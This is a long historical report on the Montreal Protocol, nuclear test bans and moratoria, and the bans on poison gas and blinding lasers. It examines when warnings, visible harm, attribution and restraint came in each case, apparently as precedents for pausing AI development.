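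Benedick thought the treaty broke this deadlock by guaranteeing that the market for CFCs would shrink. Its targets were beyond the best technology of 1987, but companies soon caught up. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. AT&T and a small Florida company developed a solvent from citrus fruit that could replace one CFC in cleaning circuit boards. Other electronics companies redesigned their processes to work without CFCs.

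### Trade rules and money for poorer countries

A country that stayed outside the treaty could have expanded its own CFC industry while others cut back. Article 4 of the protocol reduced the gains from doing so. It required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to them. It also provided for bans on imported products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The effect of these rules grew as more countries joined.

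Trade restrictions could not make the treaty fair to countries that had contributed little to ozone depletion. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that it was a "rich man's problem" and needed a "rich man's solution". The protocol gave developing countries with low CFC use ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to adopt substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Their participation mattered because rising demand for refrigerators in such large countries could have cancelled much of the reduction in CFC use elsewhere.

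### How a 50% cut became a phase-out

Halving CFC use would not have repaired the ozone layer. Some CFCs survive for a century or more, so the amount in the air depends on decades of emissions. If emissions stay constant, the amount of a CFC that lasts 100 years on average keeps rising until it equals a century's worth of emissions. The atmosphere held far less than that in 1987, so the amount of chlorine would have kept growing even if the world had halved its emissions.

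The negotiators had expected to revise the treaty. It required members to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from panels of independent experts. These panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals.

Members can change the rules in two ways. An adjustment speeds up the timetable for a chemical already on the list. A large majority can adopt an adjustment if members cannot reach consensus. Once adopted, it binds every member without further ratification. An amendment adds new chemicals and applies only to countries that ratify it. Governments could therefore tighten the limits on CFCs quickly once they had agreed to control them.

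| Meeting | Limit on the original CFCs in industrial countries | Chemicals covered |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% below 1986 levels from mid-1998 | Five CFCs and three halons |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Added other CFCs and carbon tetrachloride, a solvent |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Added methyl bromide, a pesticide, and HCFCs, which were less damaging substitutes for CFCs |

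The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90. Regular reviews made these changes easier, but governments agreed to them because of the evidence and the substitutes. The London meeting took place two years after scientists had attributed the damage to CFCs and DuPont had changed its position. If research had shown that CFCs were not causing the damage, governments could have used the same reviews to relax the limits.

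A modest first agreement could also have delayed stronger action. In 1987 the State Department and the EPA argued that a treaty with only a 20% cut might be worse than none, because governments would wrongly think they had done enough. The promise of a review in 1990 reduced this risk. The timing of the discoveries also reduced it, since the 50% target might have lasted much longer if the proof had come ten years later.

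### The world without the treaty

Morris reviews modelling by several research groups of what would have happened without controls, and reports that the ozone layer would have become severely depleted worldwide by the middle of this century. One of these studies, led by Paul Newman of NASA in 2009, assumed that the use of ozone-depleting chemicals would keep growing by 3% a year. In that simulation, about two-thirds of the world's ozone had disappeared by 2065.

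The EPA estimates that the protocol will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Reagan's economists had estimated less than half that number, but for a different set of controls. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and NOAA has estimated that phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals will prevent 0.5 to 1°C of warming by 2100.

These simulations are better evidence of how dangerous the chemicals were than of what the treaty achieved. They assume that production would have kept growing while the ozone layer disappeared, but many governments would probably have acted once skin cancer rates rose or crops failed, even without the Montreal Protocol. CFCs already in the air would still have destroyed ozone for decades, so late action would have done much less good than it did with leaded petrol.

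### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP publish a full scientific assessment every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 edition projected ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since declined. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), WMO and UNEP have released the executive summary of the next edition and plan to publish the full assessment at the end of 2026.

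The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong polar vortex kept a larger area cold. It covered 27.1 million square kilometres at its peak. Newman calculated that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been as plentiful as in 2000.

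The treaty's exemption for feedstocks is a more serious concern. Its limits do not apply to ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for making other chemicals. Governments allowed this because they assumed only about 0.5% of the feedstock would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that feedstock emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

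Some of the substitutes have also caused harm. HFCs, which include DuPont's HFC-134a, do little damage to ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment, which members adopted in 2016 to reduce HFCs, could avoid about 0.4°C of warming by 2100. Governments are now phasing down HFCs while they finish phasing out HCFCs, the earlier replacements for CFCs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

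### The four dates

The first restraint, on spray cans, came about seven years before anyone reported damage to the ozone layer. The first international limits came after damage was visible over Antarctica but six months before scientists established its cause. Governments agreed to eliminate CFCs only after the cause was established.

| | CFCs and the ozone layer |
|---|---|
| Credible warning | June 1974 |
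| Harm publicly visible | May 1985 for the Antarctic ozone hole; March 1988 for thinner ozone over populated regions; no injuries to people that anyone had linked to ozone loss by 1987 |
| Attribution | March 1988 |
| Restraint | 1978 for the US aerosol ban; 16 September 1987 for the Montreal Protocol, in force from January 1989; 1990 and 1992 for the agreements to phase out CFCs |

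## Nuclear testing: a broken pause and a partial ban

The Montreal Protocol grew stricter as scientists learned more about ozone. Efforts to end nuclear testing, by contrast, began with a halt to all tests but produced only a partial ban for more than thirty years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but allowed them underground. By then people had known for nine years that a test could injure civilians far away, but an estimate of how many Americans fallout might have killed was not published until 2001.

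### Bravo and the fallout

A nuclear explosion produces radioactive atoms, which stick to the soil or coral thrown up if the explosion is near the ground. The heavier particles fall within hours, but winds can carry the finest ones around the world before they come down. The nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr and Montford, 2003).

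On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Accounts of the expected yield range from six to eight megatons, but the bomb released 15, about 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US military, describes Bravo as the only American test that caused prompt harm to civilians. In May 1954, a military analysis found that a bomb of this size contaminated about 5,000 square miles (13,000 square kilometres) heavily enough to endanger human life.

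The fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of them died, and Burr and Montford write that radiation certainly played a part. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the test caused worldwide outrage and led to pressure for a ban.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed and tested American nuclear weapons, denied that atmospheric testing damaged anyone's health and attacked its critics. Its internal studies were less reassuring, especially about strontium-90 in food. The body absorbs this radioactive substance much as it absorbs calcium, so it collects in bones and teeth. Cows take it in with grass and pass it on in their milk. According to the JFK Library, radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959. Researchers in St Louis were meanwhile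 collecting baby teeth, and in 1961 they reported that strontium-90 in the teeth had risen during the years of heavy testing.

None of this showed how many people fallout had killed. In 1998 Congress asked health officials whether a detailed study was feasible. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Cancer Institute replied with a progress report, *A Feasibility Study of the Health Consequences to the American Population* (2001), which tentatively estimated that fallout might have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. A National Academies committee concluded in 2003 that the two agencies had used the best available data. The IEER, a research institute that campaigns on nuclear issues, estimated about 17,000 deaths, but it relied partly on the same report, so its figure is not independent confirmation.

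Both figures are statistical estimates. Doctors cannot tell which cancers fallout caused, and scientists still disagree about the effects of low doses. So official denials were hard to disprove at the time, except in the case of the people Bravo had visibly injured.

### The Geneva experts and the start of the pause

President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly because he thought it made his country look bad. In May 1954 he told his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". AEC chairman Lewis Strauss and senior Pentagon officials insisted that the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

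In March 1958 a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe gave President Eisenhower an answer to opponents of a test ban. The panel expected the United States to lead the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would leave it with important technical advantages. The panel also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could verify a ban, though it admitted that underground tests would be difficult to detect. A few days later the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put the United States under pressure to follow.

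Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to ask scientists whether anyone could monitor a ban. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer and studied four ways of detecting a test: radioactive debris in the air, sound waves, electromagnetic signals and vibrations in the ground. The experts concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified sending inspectors.

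On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to halt testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. The pause would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to begin. The three countries therefore had ten weeks' notice, and all of them carried out last-minute tests in September and October. The physicist Edward Teller, director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, told officials that the laboratory had several small devices to test before the pause began.

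### Earthquakes, caverns and inspectors

The last-minute tests complicated the talks. Data from underground explosions in an American series called Hardtack II suggested that explosions were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had believed. American officials announced this in January 1959 and wanted to discuss it, but the Soviet delegates called it a diversion and refused to reopen the technical question. They misjudged the Americans' motive but were right to suspect the numbers. The US Air Force office that analysed the data had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, and its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

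Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the military, raised a more lasting difficulty. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock absorbs less of the shock and the ground shakes less. Eisenhower's science adviser told him in July 1959 that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of 200, so a 100-kiloton test would look like one of half a kiloton. Using the inflated earthquake figures, the adviser estimated that about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year were at least that strong. Even a 10-kiloton test would have required a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and several officials doubted that anyone could dig one, but the theory held up under close examination. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

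Whether this ruled out a comprehensive ban depended on how certain detection had to be. Christian Herter, who became secretary of state in 1959, was willing to accept an imperfect system if the risk of being caught was enough to discourage cheating. Conservative Republicans in the Senate demanded one that nobody could evade. Simple probability supports Herter's position. If inspectors visited a random fifth of all unidentified tremors, a country that carried out one secret test would have a 20% chance of a visit. The chance of at least one visit would rise to about 67% with five tests (1 − 0.8⁵) and about 89% with ten. But a visit would deter cheating only if inspectors could find evidence of a test, and Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought they were very unlikely to succeed.

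Khrushchev saw the inspections as a cover for spying. He had some grounds for this, since Eisenhower valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev also had something to hide. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over inspections. In 1959 Khrushchev suggested agreeing on a fixed number of inspections each year, so that the parties would not need to vote on each one. The two sides then argued about the number for four years.

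| | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | No new offer |
| November 1961 | Inspections essential | None |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |

The negotiators came closest to an agreement in the spring of 1960. They had agreed in outline to ban all tests except underground explosions below about 20 kilotons, which were too small to monitor reliably. Their countries would observe a moratorium on these smaller explosions while scientists worked on better detection. The number of inspections and the length of the moratorium were left for a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory, and the summit collapsed.

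### The return to testing

Eisenhower declared that the United States would be free to resume nuclear testing after 31 December 1959, though he voluntarily continued the moratorium. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. American officials could not tell whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret. The director of central intelligence told President Kennedy in April 1961 that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck".

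The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to resume testing, and a Gallup poll in July 1961 found that the public approved of testing by two to one. An expert panel saw no urgent technical need to resume. Kennedy told the National Security Council in early August that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", but he worried about the reaction at the United Nations.

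Khrushchev was under similar pressure from his own military and acted first. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 150 kilotons in the atmosphere. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests two days later, but Soviet testing continued. After the third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered underground tests to begin on 15 September. He later asked Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN, "What choice did we have?" On 30 October the Soviet Union detonated a bomb of at least 50 megatons, more than three times the yield of Bravo. American atmospheric tests resumed in April 1962.

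The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, all within the sixteen months after the pause ended. That is about 150 a year, while the three powers averaged about 39 atmospheric tests a year between 1953 and 1958. The comparison exaggerates the acceleration, because the later figure includes underground tests and testing had already risen above the earlier average by 1958. Even so, the surge may have made up for many of the tests the pause had prevented, and it gives some support to the worry that AI development could speed up after a pause.

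It is less clear that the pause caused the surge. The Berlin crisis would have given both governments a reason to test anyway. A Soviet diplomat attributed the decision to resume testing to Kennedy's military build-up and the more advanced American weapons programme, and by his count the United States had already carried out many more tests. His explanation was self-serving, but it fits Bethe's argument that a halt would favour the country in the lead. The pause did preserve the American lead, which gave the Soviet military a reason to end the pause. Meanwhile, weapons designers on both sides had nearly three years to develop devices they could not test.

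The moratorium also lacked a clear purpose by the end. The nuclear powers had set a one-year limit in 1958, then let it pass without settling the question that was supposed to determine whether the halt became permanent. The recombinant DNA pause of 1974, by contrast, included a scheduled meeting to decide what would happen next.

### From Cuba to Moscow

In October 1962 the Soviet Union's deployment of nuclear missiles in Cuba brought it close to war with the United States. Both leaders became more interested in a test ban, and at the end of the year Khrushchev agreed in principle to let foreign inspectors visit Soviet territory. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Dean denied saying this, and the interpreter supported his account.

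New talks in January 1963 failed. Kennedy had authorised his negotiators to accept five inspections, but the Soviet side would not go above three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". By then Project Vela, an American programme to improve detection, had found fewer Soviet tremors that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than previously estimated, which made verification easier. American officials still wanted inspections to deter cheating, while Soviet officials cited the same findings as proof that inspections were unnecessary.

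On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington. He announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and the Soviet press printed it in full. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban only on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The talks opened on 15 July and produced an agreed text ten days later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and it came into force on 10 October.

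Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspectors, because debris from an atmospheric explosion drifts across borders, where other countries can detect it. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had told Kennedy in 1962 that under an atmospheric ban the United States could continue underground tests without worrying about Soviet cheating. The treaty did forbid underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

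Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs' support to win Senate approval, and they set four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-supported weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of other countries. The readiness programme alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. The treaty let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject endangered that country's supreme interests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

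### Fallout, crisis and strategy as causes

Public fear of fallout is the most familiar explanation for the treaty. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes two arms control scholars who call the treaty "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage. The ban covered the tests that spread the most fallout. While Kennedy was preparing to test in 1962, he worried that people would photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada, and he wanted the Nevada explosion to come at the end of the series.

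Fear of fallout cannot explain why governments agreed to a partial ban in 1963 and not earlier. Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, five years after the Bravo test, but Khrushchev rejected it because he wanted a comprehensive ban. Nor did fear of fallout stop the United States or the Soviet Union from resuming atmospheric tests after the moratorium.

The Cuban missile crisis explains more of the timing, although talks held after it still failed in January 1963. Soviet relations with China were also deteriorating. American officials thought a treaty would isolate China, which was close to building a bomb. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in Moscow, believed Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China.

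Both governments also feared that more countries would get nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy said he could imagine a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed nations in the 1970s. He worried most about China, while Soviet leaders worried about West Germany. Kennedy's arms control agency doubted that a test ban would be a major obstacle to new nuclear powers, but thought it could make further agreements easier.

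The documents that Burr and Montford collected come from inside the US government, so they contain more about strategy than about public protest. Protest still mattered because it made atmospheric testing politically damaging. But the governments gave it up only when they could keep testing underground, which cost more but provided most of the military benefit. The best explanation is that fear of fallout created the demand for a ban, the events of 1962 and 1963 made the leaders willing to compromise, and the dispute over inspections determined how much the treaty covered.

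### What the partial ban achieved

The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join and regarded the treaty as hypocrisy by countries that had already finished their most important tests. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere 22 more times, the last in 1980. Kennedy had hinted to de Gaulle that the United States might help France in ways that would make atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle would not accept help with conditions attached.

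Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant public health success, which is fair despite these exceptions, because the countries that had tested the most stopped testing in the atmosphere. But underground tests became routine, and the US State Department has acknowledged that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes credits it with slowing the spread of weapons by making tests more expensive. Eight countries have now tested nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but a 1968 treaty against their spread also helped limit the number.

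The partial ban may have delayed a complete one. Once the fallout from American and Soviet tests stopped, the public had less reason to object to the underground tests that continued. The 1963 treaty had no timetable for extending the ban to those tests, unlike the Montreal Protocol, which had regular reviews, and governments did not adopt a comprehensive treaty for another 33 years. But negotiators could not get a comprehensive treaty in 1963, and if they had refused anything less, atmospheric testing would probably have continued.

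### The comprehensive treaty of 1996

The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those underground. The five oldest nuclear powers signed it that year. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), they all understand it to forbid any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small.

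The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been ratified by 179 countries but has never come into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine countries: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed; and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

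Compliance has been much better than this legal status suggests. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. In January 2026, the world passed its previous record for the longest period without a known nuclear test (Lendon, *Good news*, 2026).

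The treaty organisation's monitoring network can already detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, a tenth of the five-kiloton limit that the Geneva experts set for underground tests in 1958. But until the treaty is in force, nobody can order the short-notice inspections it provides for. The dispute that prevented a comprehensive ban in 1963 therefore continues over very small explosions.

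### Threats to resume testing

In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order was hard to interpret, because the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing warheads, and it routinely does so without nuclear explosions. Some people took Trump to mean missile tests. On 5 November President Putin told the Russian military to begin preparing for nuclear tests.

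Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, was more specific in February 2026. He said the United States would match the low-yield explosions it attributed to its rivals but would not return to huge atmospheric tests, and he gave no date (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Yeaw cited a magnitude 2.75 tremor on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, China's old test site. He said it was almost certainly an explosion and that a large underground cavity had probably muffled it.

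This is the evasion method that Latter described in 1959. China called the accusation "outright lies". The treaty organisation found nothing that matched a nuclear test, but its head, Robert Floyd, acknowledged that its monitors could miss an explosion below 500 tonnes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and saw no unusual activity in satellite images. As of October 2026, nobody had independently confirmed the American claim, but the available data could not rule it out.

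The two sides draw opposite lessons from this uncertainty. Yeaw argues that a treaty becomes a "fig leaf" if its monitors cannot detect small tests that still give countries useful knowledge. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites until the treaty comes into force. These checks would directly address the gap in monitoring, whereas an American test would not help explain the 2020 tremor. They would also require China and Russia to admit foreigners to some of their most secret facilities, or at least to share data from them.

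The United States also has a lead to lose, having carried out 1,030 tests to China's 45. Losey reported in *Experts* (2025) that specialists expect other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the opportunity to catch up. Bethe's panel made much the same argument for a ban in 1958.

So far the governments have prepared and threatened to test but have not openly done so. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in Nevada, which it said was meant to improve the detection of muffled nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A senior Russian diplomat, Mikhail Ulyanov, has urged the nuclear powers to keep to their voluntary moratoria but said Russia would respond if anyone tested, according to El Comercio's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo*. Each government has thus made its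 restraint depend on the others', as the three powers did in 1958.

### The four dates

Governments restricted testing after Bravo had harmed the islanders and fishermen exposed to its fallout, and the cause of that harm was obvious. Scientists had by then found contamination in the wider public's food, but no one estimated the deaths until decades later. The treaty was also meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war, so it was partly anticipatory.

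The first harm is harder to date than the table implies. Families who lived downwind of the first atomic explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945, say it caused cancers among them and that nobody warned them. The Bravo test is the safer choice because its injuries were immediate and became known around the world.

| | People close to the tests | The wider public |
|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | Before March 1954, but scientists predicted far less fallout than Bravo produced | Mid-1950s |
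| Harm publicly visible | March 1954 | 1959 for contaminated wheat and milk; individual deaths were never identifiable |
| Attribution | 1954 | 2001 for the first tentative US estimate of deaths; the effects of low doses remain in dispute |
| Restraint | November 1958 to September 1961 for the moratorium; 5 August 1963 for the partial ban | The same measures; voluntary halts to all tests from 1990 in the Soviet Union and 1992 in the United States; the 1996 treaty is not in force |

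## Poison gas and blinding lasers: two bans agreed before use

States banned gas shells in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had regularly used either weapon. Governments signed the first nuclear test ban treaty nine years after fallout from the Bravo test had injured people. The gas ban collapsed in 1915, during the First World War, but twenty years after the laser ban, no violation of it had come to light. Since both bans came before regular use, timing alone cannot explain why only one held.

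### The 1899 declaration

At a peace conference in The Hague in July 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bound them only in wars with one another, and it lapsed if a country outside the agreement joined the fighting.

According to *Chemical and radiational dimension of security*, only the United States refused to sign the declaration. Correspondence published by the UK Foreign Office (1907) shows that Britain did not join until 30 August 1907. Germany, France and Austria-Hungary all ratified the declaration but still used gas in the First World War.

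The wording of the gas ban left large gaps. It covered gas in projectiles but not gas released in other ways. A shell that also scattered metal fragments arguably had a second purpose, so the ban might not cover it either. States could also keep making and storing gas. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013) reports that all the great powers had small stocks in 1914, and that civilian manufacturers, even perfume makers, could switch to chemical weapons if the contracts were good enough.

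### How the ban collapsed

France used tear gas grenades in August 1914, the first month of fighting on the Western Front. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, recount that the gas dispersed in the open air and the French gave up on it. Germany began its own experiments because it feared missing out on a valuable weapon. In October it fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops, who noticed no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions, but the gas turned to liquid in the cold.

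On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas injured or killed about 6,000 French troops. Many others fled, but Germany failed to exploit the gap they left, partly because its soldiers were reluctant to walk into the cloud.

When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the declaration banned only gas delivered by projectile. Germany was right about the cylinders, but its reply left out the gas shells it had already fired. Britain used cylinders a few months later at Loos, where the wind blew some of the chlorine back over British troops. Both sides then stopped pretending to follow the 1899 rules and turned to gas shells, firing about 66 million by the end of the war. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's 17 million dead.

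The loophole gave Germany an excuse, but it does not explain the decision to use gas. By the spring of 1915 every army on the Western Front was desperate to break the stalemate, and nobody knew how effective gas would be. Germany also feared that France would use gas first. American newspapers had wrongly reported that the French had a poison gas shell. A more carefully worded declaration would have removed Germany's legal defence but probably would not have prevented the attack.

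### The 1925 protocol and the 1993 convention

Some experts expected gas to become a permanent part of war. When the German chemist Fritz Haber received his Nobel Prize, he said that no future army could ignore it (NDU Press, 2020). General Amos Fries, who ran the US Chemical Warfare Service, thought civilised nations should use it without hesitation. Most governments disagreed. The five main victors of the First World War signed a treaty against gas in 1922, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war.

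The protocol did not ban making or storing these weapons, and it provided no inspectors. Many countries, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first, so for them the protocol was in effect a promise not to use it first. The protocol did not protect Abyssinia (now Ethiopia), where the Italian army used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936, according to History Learning's *Poison Gas and World War Two*.

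The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 filled most of these gaps. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons and requires them to destroy what they have under international inspection. By 2022 members had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared. But a government can hide weapons or make new ones, and Syria used chemical weapons before and after it joined.

### Why armies withheld gas in the Second World War

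Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas during the Second World War. They hardly used gas on European battlefields, and the few incidents in Poland may have been accidental or unauthorised. Germany was murdering people in gas chambers at the same time, so moral revulsion cannot explain its restraint in battle.

Respect for the law does not explain much either. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered it for an invasion of Japan. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, told his chief military assistant that it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic". The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)*, which quotes him, credits deterrence instead. In May 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to gas German cities if Germany used gas against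 the Soviet Union.

The cases where armies did use gas support this explanation. Italy used it in Abyssinia, and Japan used small amounts against China, which had no chemical weapons. Both attackers had signed the 1922 treaty and faced the same legal and moral objections as the armies in Europe, but their victims could not retaliate with gas.

Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on gas's low military value. They argue that by 1939 governments knew gas would not change the outcome of a battle, which nobody had known in 1915. Soldiers with masks seldom died from it. British planners preferred explosives for attacking German troops on the beaches, and would have saved gas for captured ports, where dockworkers had no protection. Gas was still of some use against soldiers with masks, because they could not see, breathe or shoot as well while wearing them.

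Gas's low military value and the fear of retaliation are therefore hard to separate as reasons for restraint. Gas offered only a modest advantage over a well-equipped enemy, and retaliation would have cancelled it. The advantage was larger, and retaliation unlikely, against people who had no masks or gas of their own. The 1925 protocol also helped, though less, because "no gas" was a simple rule and each side could tell at once if the other had broken it.

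### The Red Cross campaign against blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. Lasers can also blind people, because the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, making the beam at least 100,000 times more intense. The beam can burn the retina or burst its blood vessels, and doctors in the 1990s had no treatment for the damage. Binoculars make the injury worse because they collect more light.

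In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, writes that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and took part in the later negotiations. Sweden made further proposals at the United Nations in 1988, again without success, according to a document in the ICRC's casebook.

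The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At one of them, the experts compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, the experts disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding lasers, but the great majority wanted a specific rule.

In 1994 the ICRC published a short brochure with a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Inter Press Service described the image of blind men walking hand in hand from the trenches as part of the war's mythology. The campaign against blinding lasers could therefore show people what mass blinding looked like before anyone had used lasers that way.

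The ICRC also warned that blinding lasers would spread quickly and cost no more than an ordinary rifle. A 1991 expert report predicted that rich countries would keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* credits this argument with helping to persuade armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had the weapons. The cost claim was a forecast, and the main American model was expected to cost at least $85,000.

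### The American and Chinese weapons

The United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons by 1995, according to estimates in Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would mount on a rifle. The army described it as a weapon against optical equipment but also said it could burn a person's retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). On 31 August 1995 the government approved a $16.8 million contract for the first batch, and the army planned to buy about 2,500.

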